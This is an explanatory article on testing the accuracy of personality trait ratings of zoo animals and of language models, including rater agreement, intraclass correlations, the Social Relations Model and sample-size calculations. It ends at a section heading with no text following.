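# How to tell whether a personality rating of an animal or a language model is accurate

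## What it means for a trait rating to be accurate

A personality rating is a judgment, usually expressed as a number, of how strongly an individual shows some lasting tendency. A zookeeper who has looked after a group of chimpanzees for years may call one of them "sociable". Comparative psychologists, who study behavior across species, collect such judgments for research by asking keepers to score animals on lists of trait words. More recently, researchers have begun to rate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on similar words.

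A keeper who calls a chimpanzee "sociable" may be sincere and still tell us little about him. She may have seen him on a good day, or be fond of him and give him high marks for everything. She may call him sociable because he is a young male and she believes young males generally are. Or she may mean only that he often sits near the others, in which case a later finding that he does so would only repeat her observation, not confirm that he is sociable.

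### Traits, ratings and codings

A trait is a lasting tendency on which individuals differ, so a trait rating compares an individual with others. A keeper who calls a chimpanzee sociable is claiming that, across situations, it seeks company more than its groupmates do, though it may sit alone when it is ill. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a section of a textbook by the personality psychologist David Funder (W. W. Norton), gives a human example: nearly everyone talks more at a party than in line at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative one in the line too.

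A trait rating is a score that a rater gives a subject (the animal, person or model under study) on a trait word, based on overall impression. It is one of the two main ways researchers measure animal traits, according to Gosling's (2001) literature review, *From mice to men*. *Bonobo personality traits are heritable and associated with vasopressin receptor gene 1a* used ratings of 154 bonobos by people who knew them, mostly keepers. The raters scored every animal on 54 adjectives, each with a short description tying it to behavior, from 1 (little or none of the trait) to 7 (an extremely large amount).

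In behavior coding, an observer counts or times defined acts, such as grooming another chimpanzee, with as little interpretation as possible. According to *Testing for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees*, ratings are quick and work for large samples, but critics call them subjective and anthropomorphic; coding ties the description to what animals do in their ordinary lives but takes a lot of time.

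### Reliability, validity and the correlation coefficient

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, whether with another rater, on another day or with other items meant to capture the same trait. It is valid if it measures the trait it is named for. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten keepers might all call the largest male "aggressive" because he is large.

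Researchers usually express both properties with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. For example, r is positive if chimpanzees with higher sociability ratings groom more, negative if they groom less, and near zero if ratings and grooming are unrelated.

Suppose 100 of 200 chimpanzees have high sociability ratings, the other 100 have low ones, and 100 of the 200 are heavy groomers. If the correlation between ratings and grooming is r = 0, 50 of the high-rated animals will be heavy groomers, as expected by chance. At r = .30 the number is 65, and at r = .50 it is 75. The proportion is one half plus half of r. Psychologists call this the Binomial Effect Size Display, and W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* uses it to show that a stranger's rating at r = .30 is about twice as likely to be right as wrong.

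That reading makes the ratings look a little more accurate than they are, because it treats every animal as simply high or low. If both scores follow a bell curve and each is split at the middle, the counts are about 60 for a correlation of .30 and 67 for .50. Another common reading squares r to get the share of variation in grooming that the ratings account for, which is 9 percent at .30 and 25 percent at .50. Either way, a correlation of .30 is useful for sorting many animals but says little about any one of them.

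Reliability also limits validity. In standard measurement theory, a score's expected correlation with anything else is at most the square root of the score's reliability. If two keepers' ratings of a trait correlate at .33, one keeper's ratings should correlate at most about .57 with even a perfect measure of the trait.

### How the criteria arose

Psychologists had this argument about people before they had it about animals. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that people's behavior varies too much from one situation to the next for broad traits to be of much use. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers repeatedly found between questionnaire scores and almost any measure other than another questionnaire. He excluded correlations between questionnaires, which he knew were often much higher. *Persons, behaviors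 and situations* (Funder, 2009) reprints the passage and adds that the psychologist Richard Nisbett later raised the limit to .40.

Defenders of traits had several replies. Seymour Epstein pointed out that a single act is an unreliable measurement, so a fair test of "sociable" should average over many occasions. Funder and Daniel Ozer went after the idea that .40 is small. They went back to classic experiments on obedience, helping and attitude change, the showpieces for the power of situations, and found effects equivalent to correlations of between .36 and .42. If traits are negligible at that size, so are situations. (A later review put the typical effect in social psychology experiments at only .21.)

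Funder, who took part in the person-situation debate, now regards it as over. The abstract of *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* instead says that each side is partly right, because traits are poor guides to what someone does at a given moment but good guides to how that person usually acts over long periods. That seems the right standard for a keeper's rating too. If she rates an animal "sociable", the rating should predict how it usually behaves over long periods, not what it will do at a particular moment.

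Douglas Kenrick and Funder summarized the lessons of the argument over traits in a 1988 article, *Profiting from Controversy*. They took the objections to traits one at a time and collected the evidence against each. Gosling and Vazire (2002), in *Are we barking up the right tree?*, drew three criteria from that article and applied them to animals.

For a trait rating to be accurate, independent observers have to agree on it. Gosling and Vazire used human ratings as their benchmark, since two people's ratings of a third typically correlate at around .50. The average correlation across 21 studies of animal ratings was .52, so they concluded that animal ratings met this criterion. Agreement can vary widely between traits, though, so how much to trust a rating depends partly on the trait. In a 1997 study by James King and Aurelio Figueredo, raters of chimpanzees agreed well on "dominant" (.61)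 and hardly at all on "erratic" (.10), with a mean of .33.

Ratings also have to predict behavior and real-world outcomes. Gosling and Vazire cite black rhinoceroses, among which those that keepers rated as more fearful took longer to approach a new object. They also cite cheetahs, among which those that did not breed were rated more tense and fearful than those that did, but did not differ on other traits. They judged the criterion provisionally met and asked for more research. Their caution was fair, since by their own account only a few animal studies had tested this criterion.

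Finally, ratings have to reflect the animal and not the observer's implicit personality theory, meaning the observer's beliefs about which traits go together. A person who thinks playful creatures are also affectionate may rate a chimpanzee as both after seeing only the play. Gosling and Vazire responded to this concern by citing studies that used no trait words. Jan van Hooff recorded chimpanzees' expressive behavior act by act and found that some acts clustered as social play and others (touching, grooming, embracing) as affinity. A study of 73 baby octopuses found four clusters of behavior. Word meanings cannot have produced these clusters, which resembled the ones in ratings where researchers could compare the two methods.

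Gosling and Vazire added that raters cannot simply be copying out their picture of human personality, because different species yield different trait structures. But people may well hold different beliefs about hyenas and chimpanzees, which could also produce different structures. Gosling and Vazire called this criterion provisionally met as well, though in their abstract they wrote without qualification that ratings do not merely reflect observers' theories.

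### Why internal consistency proves little

A year later, *A Dog's Got Personality*, by Gosling, Virginia Kwan and Oliver John, applied a somewhat different list of criteria to ratings of dogs and their owners, and found that the ratings of dogs were about as accurate. The criteria were internal consistency, consensus and correspondence, and only internal consistency was new. Consensus is agreement between independent raters, as in the 2002 list. Correspondence means that ratings match what other people see the subject do, which is the behavioral half of Gosling and Vazire's prediction criterion.

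It measures how closely the items of one trait scale go together. Suppose a sociability scale has four items, such as "sociable", "friendly", "affectionate" and "seeks company". If animals that score high on one tend to score high on the others, the scale is internally consistent. Researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and on their average correlation with each other. In its standardized form:

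alpha = (k × average r) / (1 + (k − 1) × average r)

Four items with an average correlation of .50 give an alpha of .80, which most researchers would accept. Ten items with an average correlation of only about .29 give the same alpha, because alpha rises with the number of items.

A low alpha shows that the items do not belong on one scale and should not be added up, but a high alpha shows very little about the animal. If the keeper mixes up two chimpanzees and fills in each one's form with the other in mind, every rating of those two is wrong, yet alpha does not change, because it depends only on how the items line up within each form. A rater who had never met the animals could also produce a high alpha by guessing a first answer for each and then treating "friendly" and "affectionate" as near-synonyms of it. Internal consistency is therefore something to check before testing accuracy,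 but it is not a test of accuracy.

### Seven tests and the explanations they rule out

The remaining criteria combine into four tests: agreement, the origin of the trait structure, match with coded behavior, and prediction of later outcomes. Three more tests are needed. The first is whether a trait holds over time. The introduction to *Personality in Capuchin Monkeys (Sapajus apella)* requires this as well as consistency across situations, but neither list makes it a separate criterion. The second is whether raters can tell one trait from another, which neither list treats separately, though the cheetah result is relevant. The third is evidence from biology, which Gosling and Vazire included in their outcomes but which serves a different purpose from evidence about behavior.

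| Test | What researchers check | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Do people who rate independently rank the subjects alike? | Noise, such as one rater's whim |
| Origin of the trait structure | Do traits go together in behavior as they do in ratings? | A shared stereotype about which traits go together |
| Stability | Do subjects keep their places weeks or years later? | A passing state, such as illness |
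| Match with coded behavior | Do ratings line up with other observers' counts? | A shared stereotype about the kind of subject |
| Distinctness of traits | Does a sociability rating go with sociable acts more than with bold ones? | Halo, a general good or bad impression |
| Prediction of later outcomes | Does the rating forecast something that has not happened yet? | Circularity: the rater restates what she has already seen |
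| Biological or internal correlates | Does the rating go with something other than behavior? | Circularity: the outcome is part of what the trait word means |

Agreement among judges comes first because without it there is nothing to explain, but it isn't enough to show that a rating is accurate. Funder and Melinda Blackman had people watch videotapes of strangers in conversation for 5 to 30 minutes and then describe one of them. Agreement among the judges barely changed with more viewing (.24 at 5 minutes, .26 at 30), while agreement between the judges and the strangers' own self-descriptions rose from .21 to .27. According to the W. W. Norton textbook, judges agree early on because they share stereotypes, which they gradually drop as they see more of the person. The gain is small, and self-descriptions can be wrong. Still, we would expect this pattern if some of the early agreement had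 nothing to do with the person being judged.

The stereotype can also be about the trait words themselves. In 1979 and 1980, Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that when people rate others from memory, the correlations among the trait ratings come mostly from similarities in the words' meanings and much less from what the rated people did. Romer and Revelle (1984) set out to refute this systematic distortion hypothesis in *Personality Traits*.

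A rating can be circular in two ways, so it needs two tests. A keeper might call a chimpanzee sociable because she watched him groom all morning, and checking the rating against a later outcome deals with that problem. But if the later outcome is more grooming, a skeptic can still object that "sociable" just means "grooms a lot", so the outcome should also be something outside the definition of the trait. In a study of rhesus macaques by John Capitanio and colleagues, the more sociable monkeys mounted a stronger immune response after researchers inoculated them with simian immunodeficiency virus, and immune response is not part of what "sociable" means.

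For about thirty years, until the mid-1980s, many psychologists avoided studying accuracy, partly because checking one person's judgment against another's seemed only to raise the question of who was right. Researchers got past this problem by treating a judgment like a psychological test and checking whether different kinds of evidence agreed. A rating that passes all seven tests could still be wrong, but someone who doubted it would need a separate explanation for each result.

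### Two ways to rate a language model

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model version is one fixed set of the numbers that training produced, and companies often release a new version under nearly the same name. A system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever runs the service places before the conversation, and it can make the same version curt or effusive. Keepers rating a chimpanzee rarely have to specify anything similar, but the claim "This chatbot is agreeable" is incomplete until someone specifies the version and the prompt.

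Researchers rate models in two ways. In self-report, they give the model a personality questionnaire, often one written for people, and score its answers. In observer report, people or other models rate transcripts of the model talking and working. A model that does the rating is called an LLM judge.

Human personality psychology developed around self-report, and Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, argue that researchers have badly neglected ratings by family, friends and strangers. Self-report has an advantage for traits that are hard to observe, such as a tendency to worry, because people know things about their own worrying that their friends do not. Researchers cannot assume that a language model has comparable access to its own tendencies. It has also learned from a great deal of text in which people describe themselves, so it could give consistent answers,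 with a high alpha, regardless of how it behaves in conversation.

Mischel's exclusion of correlations between questionnaires applies here. Funder warned his own field that nobody cares about questionnaire responses for their own sake, and that researchers have to show that the responses are relevant to behavior that matters. Researchers need to show the same for a model's questionnaire score before anyone reads it as a description of the model. Only transcript ratings resemble the keeper's ratings, since in both cases an outsider watches the subject act and then scores it on a trait.

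## Choosing subjects and raters, and what goes into a rating

Any test of accuracy compares subjects with one another, so a researcher first has to decide what counts as one subject. This is rarely hard with animals. A chimpanzee has one body and one history, so watching him on thirty mornings gives thirty observations of one subject.

A language model has no such boundary, because the same version can hold thousands of conversations at once under different system prompts. A persona prompt, which instructs a model to act as a described character, can have it play a shy librarian in one conversation and a drill sergeant in another.

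### What counts as one subject

The right unit to rate depends on the claim. If someone says that one company's model is more cautious than another's, they are comparing model versions, and the prompts and conversations are only occasions for observing them. If someone says that an airline's customer-service bot is curt, they are describing a model version together with the airline's system prompt.

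In persona research, the subjects are the characters. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) had several language models rate described personas and compared their ratings with people's. A researcher who gives one model 200 persona prompts can count 200 subjects, but her results will describe how that model plays characters, not how it behaves without a persona or how it differs from other models.

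Repeated runs can also inflate the apparent number of subjects. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave questionnaires to 25 language models from 17 developers, 30 times each, and collected 258,097 responses, but the study still had only 25 subjects. When grouping the questionnaire items into traits, Contreras therefore weighted the runs so that each model counted once.

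Even 25 overstates the number of independent subjects, because twelve of the models came from four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek), and models from one developer share training data and methods, much as sibling chimpanzees share genes and a mother. Contreras reran the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. Most traits hardly changed, but without OpenAI's four models the verbosity trait scored .61 on an index where .95 or more means that two versions of a trait are equivalent.

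### How many subjects a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that really exists, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of subjects, n, that they need for a correlation of r is approximately:

n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the cutoff for the 5 percent test, and 0.84, the margin that gives 80 percent power. The function artanh stretches the correlation scale so that chance errors have about the same spread everywhere on it. For r = .30 it gives .31, so a study needs about 85 subjects. A study with 25 subjects has 80 percent power only if the true correlation is about .53 or higher. If the true correlation is .30, that study will miss it about seven times in ten.

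A study of 25 models would therefore usually miss correlations the size of Mischel's "personality coefficient". Some animal studies are smaller. *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* reports ratings of 14 chimpanzees, enough to usually detect correlations of about .69 or larger. King and Figueredo's 1997 sample, described in *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, had 100 zoo chimpanzees, enough for correlations of about .28 or larger.

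Unreliable ratings make the problem worse. The 25 models' questionnaire scores for verbosity correlated at .40 with people's ratings of their responses, with a margin of error from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The human ratings of verbosity and deference each had a reliability of only .31, which limits any correlation with them to about .55. A study of 25 models can reliably detect only correlations of about .53 or larger, so this one had good odds of detecting a link on those two traits only if the link was nearly perfect.

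More raters would raise the cap, but they would not add subjects. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which 395 people rated a mock-up chatbot and two working ones that the researchers had designed to show particular personalities. That is a large sample for questions about users, such as whether a chatbot's personality affects their satisfaction. But to test whether ratings track differences between chatbots, the chatbots are the subjects, and the study had very few.

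### Who does the rating

Zoo raters usually know their subjects well. For *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees*, several keepers and researchers rated each animal, and some had known the animals for decades. Contreras's human raters were 151 people recruited online, who read samples of the models' responses and gave 906 ratings. A typical model's score was based on 37 ratings. These raters had seen little of any one model, but they could all judge the same kind of material.

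It helps if every rater rates every subject. Keepers generally know only the chimpanzees at their own zoo, so a zoo that seems full of sociable animals may just have keepers who give high ratings. The same problem can arise with LLM judges. Contreras used three, and let none of them rate models from its own provider, because LLM judges tend to favor their own output. This rule is sensible, but it left Anthropic's models with no scores from the Anthropic judge. If that judge was harsher than the other two, Anthropic's models would be rated too high unless the analysis corrected for each judge's severity.

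### Splitting a rating into its parts

The Social Relations Model is a statistical method for working out how much of a set of ratings comes from the subjects and how much from the raters. The psychologist David Kenny, who helped develop it, designed it for groups of people who rate each other. Chimpanzees don't rate their keepers, but the arithmetic works with ratings in one direction too:

rating = overall average + subject + rater + pairing + error

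The subject part is how far raters in general place this animal above or below the others. The rater part is how generous this rater is with every animal. The pairing part is what this rater sees in this animal that the first two parts don't account for, perhaps because it behaves differently with her. Error is anything that would not recur if she rated the animal again, such as a slip of the pen.

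Take an invented example, in which three keepers rate four animals for sociability from 1 to 7:

| Animal | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Animal's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater's average | 4.25 | 3 | 4.75 | 4 |

Animal A is 2 points above the overall average of 4, and Rater 1 is 0.25 above it, so we would expect Rater 1 to give A a 6.25. She gave a 6, which leaves −0.25 unexplained. Doing this for all twelve cells, squaring the leftovers and adding them up gives 1.5. Dividing by 6, the number of leftovers that are free to vary (3 × 2), gives a residual variance of 0.25.

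The four animal averages have a variance of 2.67. Each average comes from three ratings, so this variance includes a third of the residual variance of 0.25, or 0.08. Subtracting this leaves 2.58 for the subjects. The three rater averages have a variance of 0.81, and subtracting a quarter of the residual variance leaves 0.75 for the raters. The subject, rater and residual variances add up to 3.58, of which the subjects account for 72 percent, the raters for 21 percent and the residual for 7 percent.

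Without the subtraction, the estimated variance depends on how many individuals are in the study. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, works through ratings that six people gave each other. The uncorrected variance among raters is 1.77 for all six people, 1.89 when calculated from groups of five of them, and 2.11 from groups of four. After the subtraction, all three estimates are 1.31. When the true variance is close to zero, the subtraction can produce a negative estimate, which researchers treat as zero.

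If the keepers in the table rate only B and C, the subject share falls to zero, because both animals average 4. The keepers are no worse at rating than before. The shares describe a particular set of subjects and raters, so even good raters will look useless if the subjects are all alike.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports a study in which language models scored translations. The language of the text accounted for 32.5 percent of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge for 0.6 percent. Leaving out the only dataset in which translation quality really varied between languages cut the language share to 3 percent and raised the judge share to 4.8 percent. Ratings of chatbots' politeness may show the same effect, because companies have trained them all to be polite assistants, so differences between chatbots may account for less of the variation and differences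 between judges for more.

### Why one rating per pair is not enough

Most of the residual in the table comes from animal C, which Rater 1 scored 0.75 higher than expected and Rater 3 scored 0.75 lower. C may really be friendlier with Rater 1, who perhaps feeds it, and that would be pairing. Or Rater 1 may have misread the form, and that would be error. Because each rater rated each animal only once, we can't tell which it is from the ratings alone. The encyclopedia entry *Social Relations Model* accordingly lists the last component as "unique dyadic relationship or error".

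To separate them, Kenny says, researchers need at least two measures of the same thing, either at two times or in two ways. Suppose the keepers fill in the form again a month later, and the new leftovers correlate at .60 with the old ones. Then 60 percent of the residual variance, 0.15, is pairing and the other 0.10 is error. (This assumes the keepers don't remember their old answers. If they do, some of the errors will recur and look like pairing.)

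The pairing of rater and subject is likely to matter more with chatbots than with animals. Two keepers watch the same chimpanzee, but two chatbot users read different conversations, each shaped by the user's own messages. A user who writes abruptly may get abrupt replies and rate the chatbot as cold, and her rating would be accurate for the conversations she had. Giving all raters the same transcripts removes this source of disagreement, but it also prevents the study from measuring it.

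### Do people project themselves onto animals?

The rater part can also show where a rater's general tendencies come from. If people who describe themselves as anxious give higher anxiety ratings to everyone they rate, they are probably projecting their own anxiety. Psychologists call this assumed similarity when the subjects are human. In animal ratings, it is a form of anthropomorphism, the usual criticism of such ratings.

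In *Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception*, Kwan, Gosling and John (2008) used the Social Relations Model in two studies to compare how people perceive other people with how they perceive dogs. People projected their views of themselves and of others onto dogs no more strongly than onto other humans. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Beastly Selves*, Kwan goes further and writes that projection seems to be a greater problem in judgments of humans.

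This is good evidence against trusting ratings of animals less than ratings of people. It doesn't show that ratings of dogs are free of projection, since people project onto each other too. It also may not apply to animals that people know less well.

Kwan and her colleagues also found that stereotypes based on appearance affect how people see dogs, and the Social Relations Model handles this less well. If all the raters think that dogs with floppy ears are gentle, the analysis attributes their agreement to the dogs. So the 72 percent in the keepers' table is the share the raters have in common, and some of it could be a shared mistake.

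### Cronbach's four components

The Social Relations Model compares ratings with each other. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach looked at what happens when researchers compare them with the truth, or with their best stand-in for it. At the time, researchers looking for good judges of personality often added up the gaps between a judge's answers and the correct ones. Cronbach showed that such a total mixes four different things. Here is an invented case, with one keeper, two animals and two traits:

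| Animal | Sociable: true score | Sociable: keeper | Fearful: true score | Fearful: keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The average squared error is 1.5. It breaks down as follows:

- Elevation is the keeper's general level. Her ratings average 5 and the true scores average 4, so she is off by 1, which contributes 1.0 to the error.
- Differential elevation is how well she places each animal's average across all traits. She gives E an average of 5.5 and F an average of 4.5, but both should be equal. This contributes 0.25.
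- Stereotype accuracy is how well she knows the typical profile. These animals are on average 2 points more sociable than fearful, and her ratings show the same gap, so the error is zero.
- Differential accuracy is how well she knows which animal stands out on which trait. E is more sociable and less fearful than F, but she sees only half of that difference. This contributes the remaining 0.25.

Two-thirds of the keeper's error comes from her generous use of the scale, which would not affect any correlation. She also has a perfect score for stereotype accuracy, but she could have got that without meeting either animal, by knowing what chimpanzees are like.

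Raters of people can also be accurate just by knowing what most people are like. W. W. Norton describes a study in which women judged others more accurately than men did, but only because they had a better idea of the average person. Other research found that people who tend to describe everyone favorably are more accurate, since most people are fairly honest and kind. Similarly, a rater who calls every chatbot polite, wordy and cautious will be right about most of them, but that doesn't show she can tell one from another, which is what matters for a trait rating.

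### How an accurate rating comes about

Under Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model (1995), a judge can assess a trait correctly only if the subject does something relevant to the trait, this behavior is available to the judge, and the judge detects it and utilizes it, meaning she interprets it correctly.

Relevance depends heavily on the situation. A keeper may never learn how a chimpanzee treats strangers if no stranger joins the group. A user who only asks a chatbot for recipes won't learn whether it sticks to a correct answer when someone pushes back. W. W. Norton's example is that a party reveals more about people than a bus ride, where almost everybody just sits. A system prompt that scripts most of a chatbot's replies similarly limits what a conversation reveals about it. Contreras dealt with this by writing 20 user prompts, four for each trait, that invited the relevant behavior without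 requiring it.

The keeper and the user differ most in availability. The keeper has years of contact and sees the animal's whole body, though not at night, while the user has only text. Losing the other cues matters in job interviews, which are less valid for judging personality by telephone than in person. But a chatbot has no face or tone of voice, and in a plain conversation the text is everything it does. The user usually can't see the system prompt, so she can't tell whether a curt reply reflects the model or the instructions of the company running it. She also can't see other people's conversations. And if the model has been working on its own, editing files or running programs, she may see only its summary.

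The judge then has to notice the behavior. A keeper who is cleaning an enclosure may miss a brief gesture and cannot go back to see it. A user can reread a language model's replies, but she may skim a long one, and people easily overlook flattery aimed at them.

Raters can misread both animals and chatbots because they interpret them as they would people. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth can look as if it is smiling. The questionnaire behind *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* helps prevent this mistake by listing grimacing as a sign of fear, along with screaming and running away. A chatbot's "I'd love to help" would suggest warmth in a person, but it may be a stock phrase that many chatbots use with everyone. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) presents Funder's model alongside Egon Brunswik's Lens Model,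 in which judges infer traits from cues, and a cue helps only if it is associated with the trait. People learned their cues from human writing, and it is unclear how many of them hold for chatbots.

Some traits get through these stages more easily than others. Simine Vazire's 2010 work on what people know about themselves and each other supports the view that observers judge visible traits best. That may explain why King and Figueredo's raters agreed about which chimpanzees were dominant but not about which were erratic. Raters can see dominance at every feeding, but they need weeks to notice that a chimpanzee's behavior is erratic.

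Chatbots don't fit this pattern neatly. In Contreras's study, human ratings of verbosity tied for the least reliable (.31), even though verbosity ought to be the most visible trait. Ratings of guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, were the most reliable (.62). Verbosity ratings may have been less reliable because raters were judging unrequested extras, such as disclaimers and offers of further help, as well as length. Or the models may have differed less in verbosity than in caution, which would lower the reliability however visible the trait was.

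Subjects also differ in how easy they are to judge. Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz studied 380 people and found that accuracy varied much more with who was being judged (a spread of .20) than with who was judging (.04). Subjects who are easy to judge behave consistently across situations. A chatbot whose manner changes with every system prompt would be hard for even the best judge to rate accurately.

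### Applying these models to AI systems

No study appears to have applied the Social Relations Model to trait ratings of AI systems. The closest work is on LLM judges, which mostly rate the quality of answers or essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checks language models that grade student essays much as an examination board would check human graders. It looks at how severe each model is, whether its overall impression of an essay affects its separate marks, and whether its grading changes from one version to the next. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* found that the choice of judge accounted for 8.7 percent of the variation in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2 percent, and the interaction between the two for 5.6 percent. So a prompt that makes one judge stricter may not do the same to another.

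Contreras comes closer, since people rated chatbots on traits and one of the checks allowed for differences between raters and between models. But the study was meant to test whether the models' questionnaire answers predicted the ratings. A full analysis would need many raters and many models, with each rater rating each model at least twice. That is a lot of work, but psychologists have done more with faces. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) analyzed about 700,000 trait ratings from about 7,000 people to find out how much of a first impression comes from the person forming it.

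In Contreras's study, LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with the number of words in a response, compared with .44 for human raters, so the judges' ratings seem to have mostly reflected length. Their ratings of responsiveness, a broader trait close to helpfulness, correlated only weakly with length, formatting or exclamation marks (.16 at most).

A chatbot's brand name could affect ratings in the same way as floppy ears. If raters know which company made a chatbot and share an opinion of that company, they will agree with each other, and the analysis will attribute their agreement to the chatbot. Removing the name may not be enough if raters recognize the chatbot's style. Showing people identical replies under two different names would test this directly, since any difference in the ratings would have to come from the name.

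## Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the subjects. They calculate it from the same variances as the Social Relations Model. For the three keepers who rated animals A to D on sociability, the variances were 2.58 for the subjects, 0.75 for the raters and 0.25 for the residual.

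### Consistency and absolute agreement

All three keepers put A at the top and D at the bottom, but Rater 2 gives lower marks than the other two. An ICC for consistency ignores that difference in generosity, while an ICC for absolute agreement counts it as error:

consistency = subject / (subject + residual) = 2.58 / 2.83 = .91

absolute agreement = subject / (subject + rater + residual) = 2.58 / 3.58 = .72

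Both figures are for a single keeper's ratings. Averaging the three keepers' ratings cuts the rater and residual variances to a third of their size, 0.25 and 0.08, and raises the ICCs to .97 and .89.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out the forms that most researchers now use. Each has a label with two numbers. The first gives the design of the study, and the second is 1 for a single rater or k for the mean of k raters. For the keepers' ratings, the six forms give:

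| Form | What it measures | One rater | Mean of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k) | Agreement when each subject has its own set of raters | .70 | .88 |
| ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) | Absolute agreement when the same raters rate every subject | .72 | .89 |
| ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) | Consistency when the same raters rate every subject | .91 | .97 |

Shrout and Fleiss give an example in which four judges rate six subjects, and the same 24 ratings produce an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .17 in one form and .91 in another. So we learn very little from an ICC reported without its form.

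An ICC from a small sample is also imprecise. With four animals, the 95 percent confidence interval around the keepers' ICC of .91 runs from .56 to .99.

### Choosing a form

The right measure depends on how the researcher will use the ratings. Suppose she wants to know whether sociable animals groom more, and the same three keepers rated every animal. Rater 2's severity lowers every animal's average by the same amount, which doesn't change the correlation with grooming, so consistency is the right measure.

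Now suppose the zoo moves every animal rated below 4 to a quieter enclosure. Raters 1 and 3 would move only D, while Rater 2 would move B, C and D. The keepers' severity affects which animals are moved, so the zoo needs to know their absolute agreement.

Researchers who study primates generally report consistency. Weiss (2017), in *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire*, defends this on the grounds that zoo raters are experts on the particular animals they rate, not a random sample of possible raters. That describes keepers fairly, but it doesn't settle whether consistency is the right measure when a study covers several zoos. Shrout and Fleiss point out that if each judge rates a separate group of subjects and the researcher then pools the groups, differences in the judges' severity add to the variation in the ratings. This happens when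 keepers rate only their own zoo's animals, so a consistency ICC may overstate the reliability of the pooled ratings.

Some evidence suggests the problem is small. If some zoos had generous keepers and others had harsh ones, an animal's rating would depend partly on its zoo. But when Weiss analyzed ratings of 145 zoo chimpanzees in a study of heritability, none of the variation in personality seemed to come from the zoos.

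### How many raters a study needs

Averaging over more raters cancels out more of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters when one rater's reliability is r:

reliability of the mean = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In King and Figueredo's 1997 study of chimpanzees, the reliability of a single rater's scores averaged .33. At that level, the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of .66, and reaching .80 takes nine raters. Higher reliability matters for every later test because it raises the ratings' maximum possible correlation with a perfect measure of the trait, from about .57 for one rater to about .81 for the average of four.

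This is the formula for Cronbach's alpha with raters in place of items, and Shrout and Fleiss note that ICC(3,k) is equivalent to alpha. Alpha across raters is better evidence of accuracy than alpha across items, because one person fills in every item on a form and may be thinking of the wrong chimpanzee. Several keepers are less likely to all make the same mistake. But the formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and they may not be.

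Shrout and Fleiss also warn against reporting the reliability of an average and then drawing conclusions about individual observers. They cite a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the warmth of 15 subjects. The averaged ratings had a reliability of .90, but a single observer's ratings had a reliability below .30. The researcher did not report the lower figure and still generalized to single observers.

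*Personality in Bonobos* (Weiss, Staes and colleagues, 2015) gives a mean reliability of .34 for one rater and .55 for the average across raters. But at least 47 of the 154 bonobos had only one rater, so the .34 figure applies to them.

### What animal studies have found

Gosling's 2001 review found that raters agree about animals (.52 on average) about as much as they do about people (around .50), but studies differ widely. In King and Figueredo's study, keepers, volunteers and researchers rated chimpanzees on 43 adjectives. The cheetah figures in the table are from a 1999 study that Gosling and Vazire cite.

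| Animals | Average agreement between single raters | Lowest trait | Highest trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees (King and Figueredo) | .33 | Erratic, .10 | Dominant, .61 |
| 14 chimpanzees | .38 | Creative, .19 | Aggressive, .50 |
| Bonobos, first round | .34 | Sensitive, .04 | Submissive, .70 |
| Bonobos, second round | .45 | Erratic, .09 | Dominant, .82 |
| Captive cats | .35 | Vigilant, .05 | Submissive, .67 |
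| Cheetahs | .67 | Playful, .48 | Active, .82 |

The 14 chimpanzees are from *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees*. The captive cats are from *Scaredy-cats don't succeed*, a study of problem-solving in the cat family. The ICCs it reports for 27 traits average .35.

Apart from the cheetahs and the second round of bonobo ratings, the averages are all between .33 and .38. These averages look much lower than the human benchmark, but Weiss writes that King and Figueredo's raters agreed about as well as raters of people do. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, a study of wild chimpanzees, cites nine earlier studies for the same claim.

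Part of the explanation may be that most of the figures in the table are for single words. Researchers usually combine several words into a broader dimension, which cancels out some of the raters' errors on each word. For bonobos, agreement between single raters averaged .34 across adjectives but .50 across the six dimensions that Weiss and colleagues built from those adjectives. So an average of .33 for words could be consistent with roughly human levels of agreement on dimensions. But a researcher who uses a single word, such as "erratic", as a measure has to accept the lower agreement.

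### Why raters agree more on some traits

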